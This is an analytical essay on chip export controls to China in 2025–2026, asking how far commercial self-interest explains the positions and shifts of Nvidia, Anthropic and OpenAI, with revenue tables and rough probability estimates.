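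Nvidia's licensed sales since then have been small. It sold about $60 million of H20s under the licences it received in August 2025. The table compares its AI chip sales to China before the H20 licence requirement, as reported in May 2025 (Nvidia, 2025), with its H200 sales in 2026.

| Quarter ending | Chips | Sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6 billion | $44.1 billion | 10% |
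| July 2026 | H200 | under $0.9 billion | $96.2 billion | under 1% |
| October 2026 | H200 and related chips | $2.4 billion | $115.8 billion | 2% |

The H20 charge and the later $0.4 billion H200 charge total $4.9 billion, about a week's profit at Nvidia's current rate. Nvidia reported net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended in October.

The H200 sales were less profitable than most of Nvidia's business. The licences require the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, which exposes them to a 25% tariff. Nvidia wrote in its August filing that it had been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers.

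Nvidia's other business with Chinese companies is much larger. The same filing shows $7.9 billion of revenue in one quarter from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, at least eight times the licensed H200 sales. That figure covers all of Nvidia's products, including gaming chips, and some of the goods may have gone to other countries. Still, this business gives Nvidia a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing even when it sells no AI chips there.

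### Whether Nvidia needs Chinese buyers now

Nvidia can't make enough chips for its other customers. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said customers' plans implied that revenue would double in the year to January 2028. She forecast growth of only about 70%, because she expected supply to remain short at least until the end of that year. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that she raised the forecast to 75% in November. On the same call, she said Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

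By a rough calculation, Nvidia has little need for China at the moment. Its revenue for the year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion. The next year's revenue would be about $740 billion if it grew by 75%, and almost $850 billion if it doubled. The difference is more than $100 billion of orders that Nvidia can't fill, which is twice Huang's estimate of the whole Chinese market. Customers often order more than they need during a shortage, so real demand may be lower, but even half of the excess would be enough to replace China.

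The tariff gives Nvidia a reason to sell chips in the US rather than in China. If a chip costs Nvidia $25 to make and sells for $100 in either country, Nvidia keeps $75 by selling it in Texas, but only $50 by selling it in China and paying a $25 tariff.

This assumes that Nvidia can sell the same chip, or use the same supplies, elsewhere, which isn't always true. Nvidia took the $0.4 billion charge for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments while it couldn't make enough of its newer chips. If Nvidia follows the January 2026 rule against diverting factory capacity from American orders, its H200 sales to China should bring in money that it couldn't have earned by making more chips for American customers.

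Kress announced the halt while standing in for Huang. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) described the new management as clearly more cautious about China. But Nvidia wasn't relying on sales to China under Huang either, since it had already left them out of its forecasts in August.

Huang may also have a political reason to defend the H200 sales, but it explains little about his position, because he had opposed the controls long before this reason arose in November. President Trump had approved the sales. Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, after hearing from senior government officials and hours after Trump called for his return.

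### Nvidia's interest once supply catches up

When the shortage ends, the $50 billion Chinese market will matter more to Nvidia. It would add about 7% to the $740 billion in sales Nvidia expects in the year to January 2028. But Nvidia has much more to lose outside China. If Huawei grew strong in its home market and then took a tenth of Nvidia's sales elsewhere, Nvidia would lose about $74 billion a year.

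Some of Nvidia's largest customers may also need its chips less in future. An analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing their own chips. Huang replied that both companies would still run their services on Nvidia's hardware around the world. If he is wrong, buyers like Alibaba and ByteDance will become more valuable to Nvidia, although Alibaba designs chips too.

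Nvidia warned investors in its August filing that open-source models could reduce demand for its products if developers mostly run them on competitors' hardware. The filing is better evidence than a speech to lawmakers that executives share Huang's stated worry about losing developers, because companies can be sued for misleading investors. It still isn't strong evidence, since companies tend to list every risk they can think of.

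Nvidia has less reason to care which country makes the best models. By July 2026 it had $99 billion of equity investments, and Kress said on the August call that it had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier labs. As a shareholder, it would gain if those labs' Chinese competitors fell behind. But Kress also said that the leading Chinese open-weight models, including Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek, run on Nvidia's chips. If a customer switches from Claude to Qwen, Nvidia's investment in Anthropic may lose value, but Nvidia can still sell the chips that run Qwen. It loses those chip sales too only if the customer runs Qwen on another company's chips. Huang's emphasis on chips over models is consistent with these interests.

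Nvidia's trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), opposes the MATCH Act, even though the bill's limits on chipmaking equipment should hurt Huawei and so help Nvidia. ITI told Axios that its members were "aligned" against all three export-control bills in the defence package. Nvidia may have gone along with other members, or worried that Beijing would retaliate.

### How the controls could help Anthropic

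Anthropic benefits if the controls hold back Chinese developers. By the earlier calculation, halving those developers' compute would put them another three or four months behind. Kimi K3 was four to five months behind when it came out, so this would widen the gap considerably and give customers more reason to pay for Claude.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and the company was preparing to go public. If a longer Chinese lag in AI raised that value by 1%, Anthropic's shareholders would gain almost $10 billion.

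The controls do less to raise the price of Chinese models for Americans, because an American cloud company can download an open-weight model and run it on American chips, however few chips the Chinese developer has. But a shortage of chips makes it harder for the developer to train its next model or serve customers from its own data centres.

Anthropic might also find it easier to get chips. Kress said in August that compute, rather than technology or customer demand, was limiting the growth of frontier labs. If China bought $50 billion of Nvidia's expected $740 billion in chips, other customers would get about 7% fewer or pay somewhat more. The effect on Anthropic would probably be smaller, because it also uses chips from Google and Amazon.

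Some proposed rules would help American chip buyers more directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* reports that Senator Warren announced plans for a chip export bill in early 2026 after meeting Amodei. She called it a reworking of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies fill American orders before exporting to China. That requirement would help American labs get chips even if it didn't slow Chinese AI.

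### What Anthropic has risked or given up

In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, as part of what Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* called a $30 billion compute pact between Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Two months later, Amodei compared selling H200s to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If he had cared only about Anthropic's business, he might have made the same case to officials in private.

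The remark doesn't seem to have done much damage. When asked in August about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic while they designed their own chips, Huang said his only regret was that he "didn't invest more and sooner". Anthropic is a large customer and a valuable investment, and it can buy chips elsewhere, so retaliating would have been expensive for Nvidia, as Amodei may well have known.

Axios reported in early 2026 that the White House sided with Huang on chip exports, so Amodei was opposing an administration with a great deal of power over Anthropic. This was less risky by September, because the White House had given senators technical help with the three bills that Anthropic supported.

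A hard line on China might also have helped Anthropic politically. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and a Pentagon official later called the company hostile to soldiers. This gave Anthropic a reason to show that it was patriotic. But Amodei had published his case for export controls more than a year before the blacklisting, so the dispute can't have been the original motive.

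In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That was probably around 5% of its annual revenue, then running at about $5 billion, and a larger share than the H200 has contributed to Nvidia's revenue in any quarter.

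But the argument about Nvidia's shortage applies here too. If Anthropic was short of compute, it could serve other customers with the compute it saved, so the refusal cost it less than the lost revenue. The refusal also made distillation harder and improved Anthropic's reputation among people worried about China.

Anthropic lost little by leaving the trade group ITI in September 2026. It gave up the group's help on other issues, but it has its own lobbyists and, as a company worth $965 billion, can easily afford them. It spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. In the second quarter it spent nearly $2 million, while OpenAI spent $1.2 million and Meta spent $6 million.

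The exit also brought Anthropic favourable attention from the bills' supporters, who included conservative groups and members of both parties. Any company that wanted the bills to pass would have had a reason to stop paying a group lobbying against them, whatever it believed about China.

In July 2026 US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. This would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from its home market. Amodei publicly rejected the idea, arguing that it wouldn't stop hostile governments or criminals from using the models.

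How much Amodei gave up by not supporting the ban depends on whether it had a real chance of being adopted. Dozens of technology companies had just signed Huang's letter opposing restrictions on open-weight models, and supporting a ban would have confirmed the suspicions of Anthropic's critics. Amodei also asked for mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. Anthropic already tests its own models, but the requirement could delay some open-weight models or keep them off the market. He accepted that less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, could be exempt.

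Anthropic was the only frontier lab that didn't sign Huang's letter. Amodei agreed with much of it, but disputed its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. His doubts favor Anthropic's business, which sells access to closed models. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain why Anthropic refused.

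### The accusations and the replies

Nvidia's best-known attack on Anthropic came in the spring of 2025, after Anthropic asked for tighter controls and mentioned smugglers who hid chips in a fake pregnancy belly or packed them with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics".

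Customs officers had caught smugglers using both methods, though the fake belly held ordinary processors, not AI chips. Nvidia was right that such methods couldn't move many AI servers. But if it meant that smuggling was rare, the Supermicro case and Huang's later Senate testimony suggest it was wrong.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down smuggling, because it or its partners usually sell the chips before they are smuggled. At the prices in the Supermicro case, servers containing the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate would have cost about $12 billion. Admitting that smuggling is widespread would also strengthen the case for laws requiring Nvidia to track its chips. EconoTimes reports that on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's interview with House members, Nvidia announced that its expanded compliance programme would cover more than 100,000 data-centre chips already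 in use. That is a small fraction of the millions it has sold.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser and Anthropic's best-known critic in the government, accused the company in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is the kind of self-serving regulation that Stigler described. Sacks was complaining mainly about state AI safety laws, which he said were hurting startups, so his charge bears only indirectly on chip controls.

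Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This answers the complaint about startups well, and anyone can check it. He also pointed to the revenue Anthropic had given up by refusing Chinese-controlled customers, which shows that the refusal has helped the company's reputation.

In July 2026 Amodei answered the accusation that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models to protect its business. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Nobody can check his goals, and an executive who did want protection would probably say the same thing.

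### Which positions self-interest explains best

The table starts with the statements and acts that self-interest explains best, so those near the bottom reveal the most about what executives believe.

| Statement or act | Cost to the company | How well interest explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Huang's claim that selling chips to China makes America stronger | None | Fully: it defends a future market |
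| Amodei's statement that protection was never his goal | None | Fully: it answers a damaging accusation |
| Nvidia's "tall tales" charge | Some credibility later | Fully: it makes tracking rules look unnecessary |
| Anthropic's lobbying for chip controls | Part of $3.5 million in half a year | Almost fully: the controls hold back rivals |
| Anthropic's exit from ITI | Help with other issues | Mostly: it was cheap and good for its reputation |
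| Huang's admission that smuggling takes place | A weaker case against tracking rules | Mostly: a denial would have been hard to believe |
| Amodei's rejection of an open-weight ban | Possible protection from cheap rivals | Partly: the ban was unpopular in the industry |
| Amodei's public attacks on Nvidia's sales to China | Risk of angering a supplier and the White House | Partly: the controls could be worth more than the risk |
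| Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies | Low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue | Partly: it saved scarce compute and hindered distillation |

The order of the last three is debatable. The refusal comes last because Anthropic gave up revenue it already had, while the other two acts only risked losses. Someone who thinks Anthropic could easily resell the compute would move the refusal up.

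These three acts also point to different beliefs. Amodei's rejection of the open-weight ban is some evidence that he wants more than protection from competitors, but it isn't evidence about whether compute matters more than know-how. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies suggests that its executives fear what Chinese companies could do with Claude, or learn from it. Only the attacks on chip sales are directly about compute, and like any support for the controls, they don't show that Amodei thinks compute explains most of America's lead.

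## How OpenAI and Nvidia changed position in 2025 and 2026

Nvidia's opposition to the controls fits both its stated beliefs and its commercial interests, so an outsider can't tell which explains it. A change of position can help show which. If a company changes its stance while the evidence about AI leads stays much the same, the reason is probably something other than its beliefs about leads.

The test can be wrong because a lab may learn something from its unreleased models that outsiders can't see, and a company can support existing export controls but oppose a new bill.

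The public evidence changed fairly little between early 2025 and late 2026. Chinese models trailed American ones by about seven months on average up to the end of 2025, and by roughly four to eight months in mid-2026. Feith (2026) told the Senate that China's best chips were falling further behind America's, largely because of the controls. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, the model's short lag is a reason to close loopholes, though it might otherwise suggest that the controls were failing. A company that supported controls in March 2025 therefore had no obvious new reason to doubt them.

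### What OpenAI asked for in 2025

In March 2025 the White House was collecting proposals for its AI policy. On OpenAI's behalf, Lehane (2025) proposed keeping the three tiers of the AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration had not yet abandoned. China would stay in the bottom tier, under "strict export controls" that included the existing limits on advanced chips. Lehane added that the government could extend the controls to chips needed for running models on a large scale and for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models. That description arguably covered the H20, which was good at running models and which Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence. The administration began requiring one a month later.

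OpenAI wanted looser rules for friendly countries. Lehane asked the government to put more of them in the top tier, remove the caps on how much compute they could buy, and coordinate a ban on Huawei's chips among them. In May 2025, OpenAI joined Microsoft and AMD in urging the Senate to champion AI chip exports, according to The Standard's *AI execs say US must increase exports improve infrastructure to beat China*. This was consistent with the March proposal, which had already included exports to allies. Both halves of that proposal suited OpenAI's business, since it competes with Chinese labs and sells services in allied countries.

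Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October and didn't mention chip sales to China. Most of his letter was about electricity. He warned of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51. His one request about export rules was to let labs do safety work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with vetted people without a long wait for a licence.

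The omission is weak evidence of a change, because the White House had asked which regulations were hindering AI, and OpenAI had no reason to list chip controls on China. But chip sales were in the news. Three days later, House members introduced the GAIN AI Act, hours after President Trump said he had discussed China's access to Nvidia's processors with Xi Jinping (Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Export Controls Backed by House After Trump-Xi Talks* (2025)).

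Lehane's account of what decides the AI race tends to match what OpenAI is asking for at the time. In March 2025 OpenAI wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, and Lehane wrote that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost theirs. In October it wanted more power plants, and he wrote that electricity "underpins the US AI advantage". By May 2026 it wanted the government to secure computing capacity, and he described compute as the most critical resource. A lab needs data, electricity and compute, so these statements don't contradict one another, but they are poor evidence of which one OpenAI's executives think matters most.

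### From one sentence to silence

By June 2026, export controls took up a single sentence of OpenAI's plan for federal AI law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks policymakers to "strengthen export controls, close known loopholes" and invest in compute, energy and infrastructure. The paragraph doesn't name China, but it includes the belief behind the controls, that advanced AI requires leading-edge chips and large-scale computing.

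As written, this request was tougher than the one in March 2025, which mostly asked the government to keep its existing controls, but OpenAI gave the subject much less attention.

On 20 October, Politico reported that OpenAI had stopped pushing for strict limits on chip exports. A congressional aide told Politico that OpenAI used to side with supporters of the limits but that its position had become "a bit more fuzzy" (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia*). Those supporters had been counting on the company's help after the midterm elections.

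Politico's sources were anonymous aides and lobbyists, and an aide who wants OpenAI's support has a reason to embarrass it in public. But some OpenAI staff also seem to have been confused. The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy* reports that in October OpenAI researcher Noam Brown shared a news story about the company's changing stance with colleagues and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?"

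A change of mind about China is a poor explanation for OpenAI's silence on chip controls. In February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding, and Semafor reported in July that OpenAI had pushed the government to act on distillation. That month, Altman was still describing the AI race as one between democracies and authoritarians (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*). A crackdown on distillation costs Nvidia little, and the White House supported one, whereas chip controls would hurt Nvidia's sales and might annoy the president.

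| Date | OpenAI on chip controls | Nvidia and the White House |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Supports "strict export controls" on China | Nvidia can still sell China the H20 |
| October 2025 | Doesn't mention chip sales to China in its letter | Trump discusses Nvidia's chips with Xi |
| February 2026 | | Nvidia completes a $30 billion investment in OpenAI |
| June 2026 | Asks for stronger controls in one sentence | Trump's policy allows licensed H200 sales |
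| August 2026 | | Nvidia agrees to guarantee up to $105 billion for an Ohio data centre |
| 20 October 2026 | Has gone quiet, according to Politico | Huang has close ties to Trump |
| About 12 November 2026 | Backs a move in Congress against China's access to chips, according to Bloomberg | Huang resigns |

### Nvidia's money and the president's views

The $105 billion guarantee covers the first phase of a data centre that OpenAI will lease and Nvidia alone will supply with chips. The guarantee makes the project easier to finance because Nvidia would bear part of any loss. It equals nearly five months of Nvidia's profit at the current rate, and few other suppliers could offer OpenAI one of similar size.

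The dates fit a commercial explanation only loosely. Lehane left chips out of his October 2025 letter before Nvidia made its $30 billion investment, but a month after OpenAI and Nvidia announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion. OpenAI then called for stronger controls in June 2026, four months after the $30 billion deal closed, so if Nvidia invested to keep OpenAI quiet, it hadn't fully succeeded by then. The August guarantee fits better because it came about two months before Politico's report, though nobody has established when OpenAI's lobbying stopped.

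An investment from Nvidia doesn't stop every lab from supporting chip limits. Axios reported that Amodei was still lobbying for them on Capitol Hill three months after Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic. But Anthropic risked less by doing this, because it has other chip suppliers.

A lobbyist gave Politico a political explanation: "There is no appetite to challenge the president at this moment." By then Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, as Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes, and later the H200. OpenAI also wanted a lot from the administration. It had asked for tax credits and loans, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee in November 2025. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had also suggested that the government could "backstop" its data centre investments, though she later tried to clarify the remark.

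However, OpenAI had already asked for tax credits and loans in March 2025, in the same letter that supported strict controls, so its wish for government help can't by itself explain the change. The president had since changed his view, and supporting the controls now risked offending him when OpenAI wanted his help.

But the administration didn't oppose every control. Its officials were already working on limits on China's remote access in August 2026, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. By September, the White House had given senators technical help with three chip bills. OpenAI could have supported these measures without opposing the whole administration. It may have worried about Trump's own reaction or Nvidia's, but the dates don't show which.

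New evidence about the effects of chip sales is the least likely explanation. In April 2026, the Commerce Secretary said that the United States had not yet sold China any of the newly approved chips (Defense One, 2026), so nobody could have learned much about the effects of selling them by the time OpenAI reduced its support for controls to one sentence.

A rough calculation shows how little OpenAI's silence reveals about its executives' beliefs. Suppose an outsider sees only a 10% chance that they had lost faith in the controls, since the public evidence gave them little reason to. Suppose also that they would go quiet with probability 0.8 if they had lost faith, and 0.6 if they hadn't but wanted to avoid trouble with Nvidia and the president. (These numbers are illustrative.) After the silence, the probability that they had lost faith is

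0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13.

### Altman's interview with Politico

Altman discussed China and chip controls in an interview with Politico in early October, shortly before the report of OpenAI's silence. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered Altman's disagreements with Anthropic about regulation. His comments on China appear in *Sam Altman专访* (Huxiu, 2026), a condensed Chinese translation of the interview, so his exact words may have differed.

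Altman said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best internal model, though he found it hard to express the lead in months. He presumably can't see Chinese labs' internal models, so he must have been guessing from their public ones. OpenAI did have at least one strong unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release it had paused because the model did not pass an internal alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

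In March 2025, Lehane had told the government that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He was discussing DeepSeek's public model R1, while Altman was comparing unreleased models, so both could be right. But each statement also suited its purpose, since a narrow lead gives the government a good reason to help OpenAI, and a wide one gives investors a good reason to buy the shares it planned to list in 2027.

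Altman also complained that many officials treat chips like the centrifuges used to enrich uranium. He argued that blocking hardware can't solve the problem in the long run, because a developer can train a model in one country and send its parameters to another over the internet.

He is right that this is easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in less than half an hour.

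But that is a reason to control who uses the chips, wherever they are, as the November rule tries to do, rather than a good reason to give up on controls. A developer that sends its model home also needs chips there to serve customers, unless it serves them from abroad.

Altman said he wanted America to have the strongest models and the most compute, and to share the benefits with other countries. So he still seems to think compute matters. His doubts about hardware limits were about the long term. Amodei, too, expects China to catch up in chips eventually, and values the controls mainly for the next few years.

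### OpenAI's support for controls in November

About three weeks after Politico's report, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was backing an initiative in Congress against China's access to AI chips, according to *OpenAI unterstützt Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China* (Seyfferth, 2026). The German article appeared early on 13 November, within about a day of Huang's resignation.

The public evidence about AI leads had hardly changed in those three weeks. The main news was Artificial Analysis' revised index, which made America's lead look larger, so it probably doesn't explain why OpenAI started asking for more protection from Chinese rivals.

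OpenAI still had financial ties to Nvidia when it spoke up again, so those ties alone can't explain both its earlier silence and its decision to end it. However, Nvidia's political trouble may have made it less able to punish a critic.

Political support for chip export controls had grown, so OpenAI could now back them with many more allies. The midterm elections were over, and Congress was about to take up the defence bill to which senators had attached the chip measures. EconoTimes' *Johnson Backs U.S. Curbs on Chip Sales to China Amid AI Rivalry* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson supported limits on shipments to China. By 24 November, many Republicans were joining Democrats in calling for tighter controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

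The timing may have other explanations. Politico's report may have embarrassed OpenAI, or staff like Brown may have demanded a clearer policy. OpenAI may also have been waiting for the bills to come up, in which case it never changed its position. All these things happened within a few weeks, so we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

But OpenAI's renewed support makes it less likely that its executives had lost faith in the controls. Suppose the probability that they would support the controls again within a month was 0.1 if they had lost faith and 0.5 if they hadn't. The outsider's estimate that they had lost faith, which had risen from 10% to 13%, then falls to about 3%. Most likely, OpenAI's executives thought the controls were useful throughout, and supporting them in public became risky for a while.

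### Nvidia's halt to H200 sales

OpenAI supported export controls in its March 2025 proposal to the White House, though it suggested changes to the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule. In August, Sam Altman told reporters he doubted that export controls would work, partly because China could build its own chip factories or find other workarounds. Nvidia opposed the diffusion rule in January 2025, and in May Jensen Huang called US chip export controls on China a failure, arguing that they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips.

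On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access. The next day Nvidia gave its first earnings report without Huang as chief executive (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Its interim management said the company had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

The resignation may have caused the halt, but it didn't cause the rule, since officials were already working on one in August. Little new evidence about AI leads could have appeared in five days, but political pressure on Nvidia had grown quickly. According to headlines on the German site that relayed Bloomberg's report, the Justice Department was investigating Nvidia on antitrust grounds, and a senator wanted a review of whether the company had become systemically important.

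The halt also cost Nvidia little, since these sales were a tiny part of its business. But that had already been true for months, so politics probably explains why it stopped in November.

The interim managers halted sales that the government had approved. If they shared Huang's belief that these sales make America stronger, they were giving up something good for both the country and the company. They therefore either doubted his argument or thought the political risk mattered more. The halt doesn't show that anyone at Nvidia changed their mind, because the interim managers may have disagreed with Huang for years.

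### Huang's return and testimony

Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning, and Washington wanted to know whether Nvidia would go back to its old policy. *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, called this the most important question for China's technology companies.

On 30 November, the day before Huang's first interview with House members, Nvidia announced several measures to enforce the export controls. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, called the measures a pivot for Huang.

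Nvidia said it would require companies that rent out its chips to verify their users' identities and locations. This could make it harder for Chinese developers to rent chips under false names. Nvidia also promised to apply the Commerce Department's new licensing rule to data centres around the world, but this was less significant because it had to obey that rule anyway.

The largest concession, at least on paper, was Nvidia's support for efforts in Congress to decide which chips, and how many, companies can sell to countries of concern. In September its trade group had asked Congress to drop three chip bills. But this general support doesn't commit Nvidia to any particular limit, so it could still argue for a generous one.

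Huang's view of chip sales to China hardly changed. On 1 December he told House members that selling even Blackwells to China would be good for America. Nvidia therefore changed its position on enforcement much more than its position on sales. Political pressure is the obvious explanation for the timing, since Nvidia announced the enforcement measures just before Congress questioned Huang.

Nvidia changed its position on smuggling more slowly, and may well have done so in response to new evidence. Between its "tall tales" remark in 2025 and Huang's admission to the Senate in December 2026, prosecutors brought the Supermicro case and smuggled chips turned up in a Chinese state company's network. Pressure from senators probably helped too. It is hard to say that the facts had similarly changed before OpenAI's silence or the H200 halt.

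The Senate hearing gave Huang strong reasons to be careful about facts. Lying to Congress is a crime, and Hendrix reports that the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all records related to the case. On points that investigators can check, such as what Nvidia knew about a customer, this makes Huang's testimony more credible than his speeches, but it adds little to the credibility of his forecasts.

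Huang's defence of the sales may be slightly more informative now than it used to be, because for years he risked very little by making it. In December he repeated it to hostile lawmakers, at a time when, according to ABC News, officials across the political spectrum were citing the scandal as a reason for tighter controls. He could have pleased many of them by saying the interim managers were right to stop the H200 shipments. But he also had Trump's support, and Nvidia will want Chinese customers again when its chip shortage ends, so he may have been protecting future business.

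If Nvidia resumes H200 shipments while the shortage lasts, short-term profit will be a weak explanation, because the sales bring in little money and would anger Congress. Not resuming them wouldn't show that Huang has changed his mind, because he may no longer have much choice. Nanos and colleagues point out that suppliers and investors have become wary of anything related to China.
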